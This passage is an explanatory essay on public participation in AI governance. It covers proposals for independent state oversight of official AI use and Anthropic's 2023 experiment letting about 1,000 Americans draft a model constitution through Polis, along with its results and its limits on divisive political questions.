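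In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that a separate branch of the state, independent of the executive, oversee official uses of AI. This would partly address the problem of governments supervising themselves. The idea comes from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a "control" power alongside the usual branches of government. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also proposes citizens' assemblies with a wider remit, including whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. Most consultations start after officials have settled that question, as the benefit recipients on Amsterdam's Participation Council found.

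### An experiment in letting the public write a model's rules

Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that companies can distort public participation to serve their own purposes. In an early test of such participation in 2023, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let about 1,000 Americans help write rules for a language model.

Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and developers use these choices to adjust its behaviour. Anthropic's staff had written the original list. For the experiment, the organisers recruited adults who had some familiarity with AI and roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region.

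The participants used Polis, an online tool where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers looked for statements with strong support in both, much as Community Notes looks for agreement between opposing sides. Staff then removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the remaining statements as training instructions.

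About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability. The two models had similar political leanings on a test based on opinion surveys.

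The experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into training rules without making the model less useful. It was less successful with political decisions. Participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty or the reverse, so the organisers left both statements out. A model still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination or gun control. If the rules don't cover the question, its training data and the company's other choices will shape the answer. Choosing rules by agreement is a sensible way to find shared ones, but it leaves out the questions that most need a democratic procedure.

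The organisers also held most of the power, since they chose the participants, wrote the first statements and decided how much agreement was enough. Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products. In March 2024 it reported adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document written mainly by its own staff, who had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

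OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025, when it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own rules. It changed some of the rules in response to disagreements, but OpenAI itself decided which changes to accept. A company that wanted to give up some of this power could say before a vote which rules the result would determine and publish its reasons for every proposal it rejected. It could also put divisive questions to a longer assembly with expert witnesses and let the participants decide whether the model should take a side.
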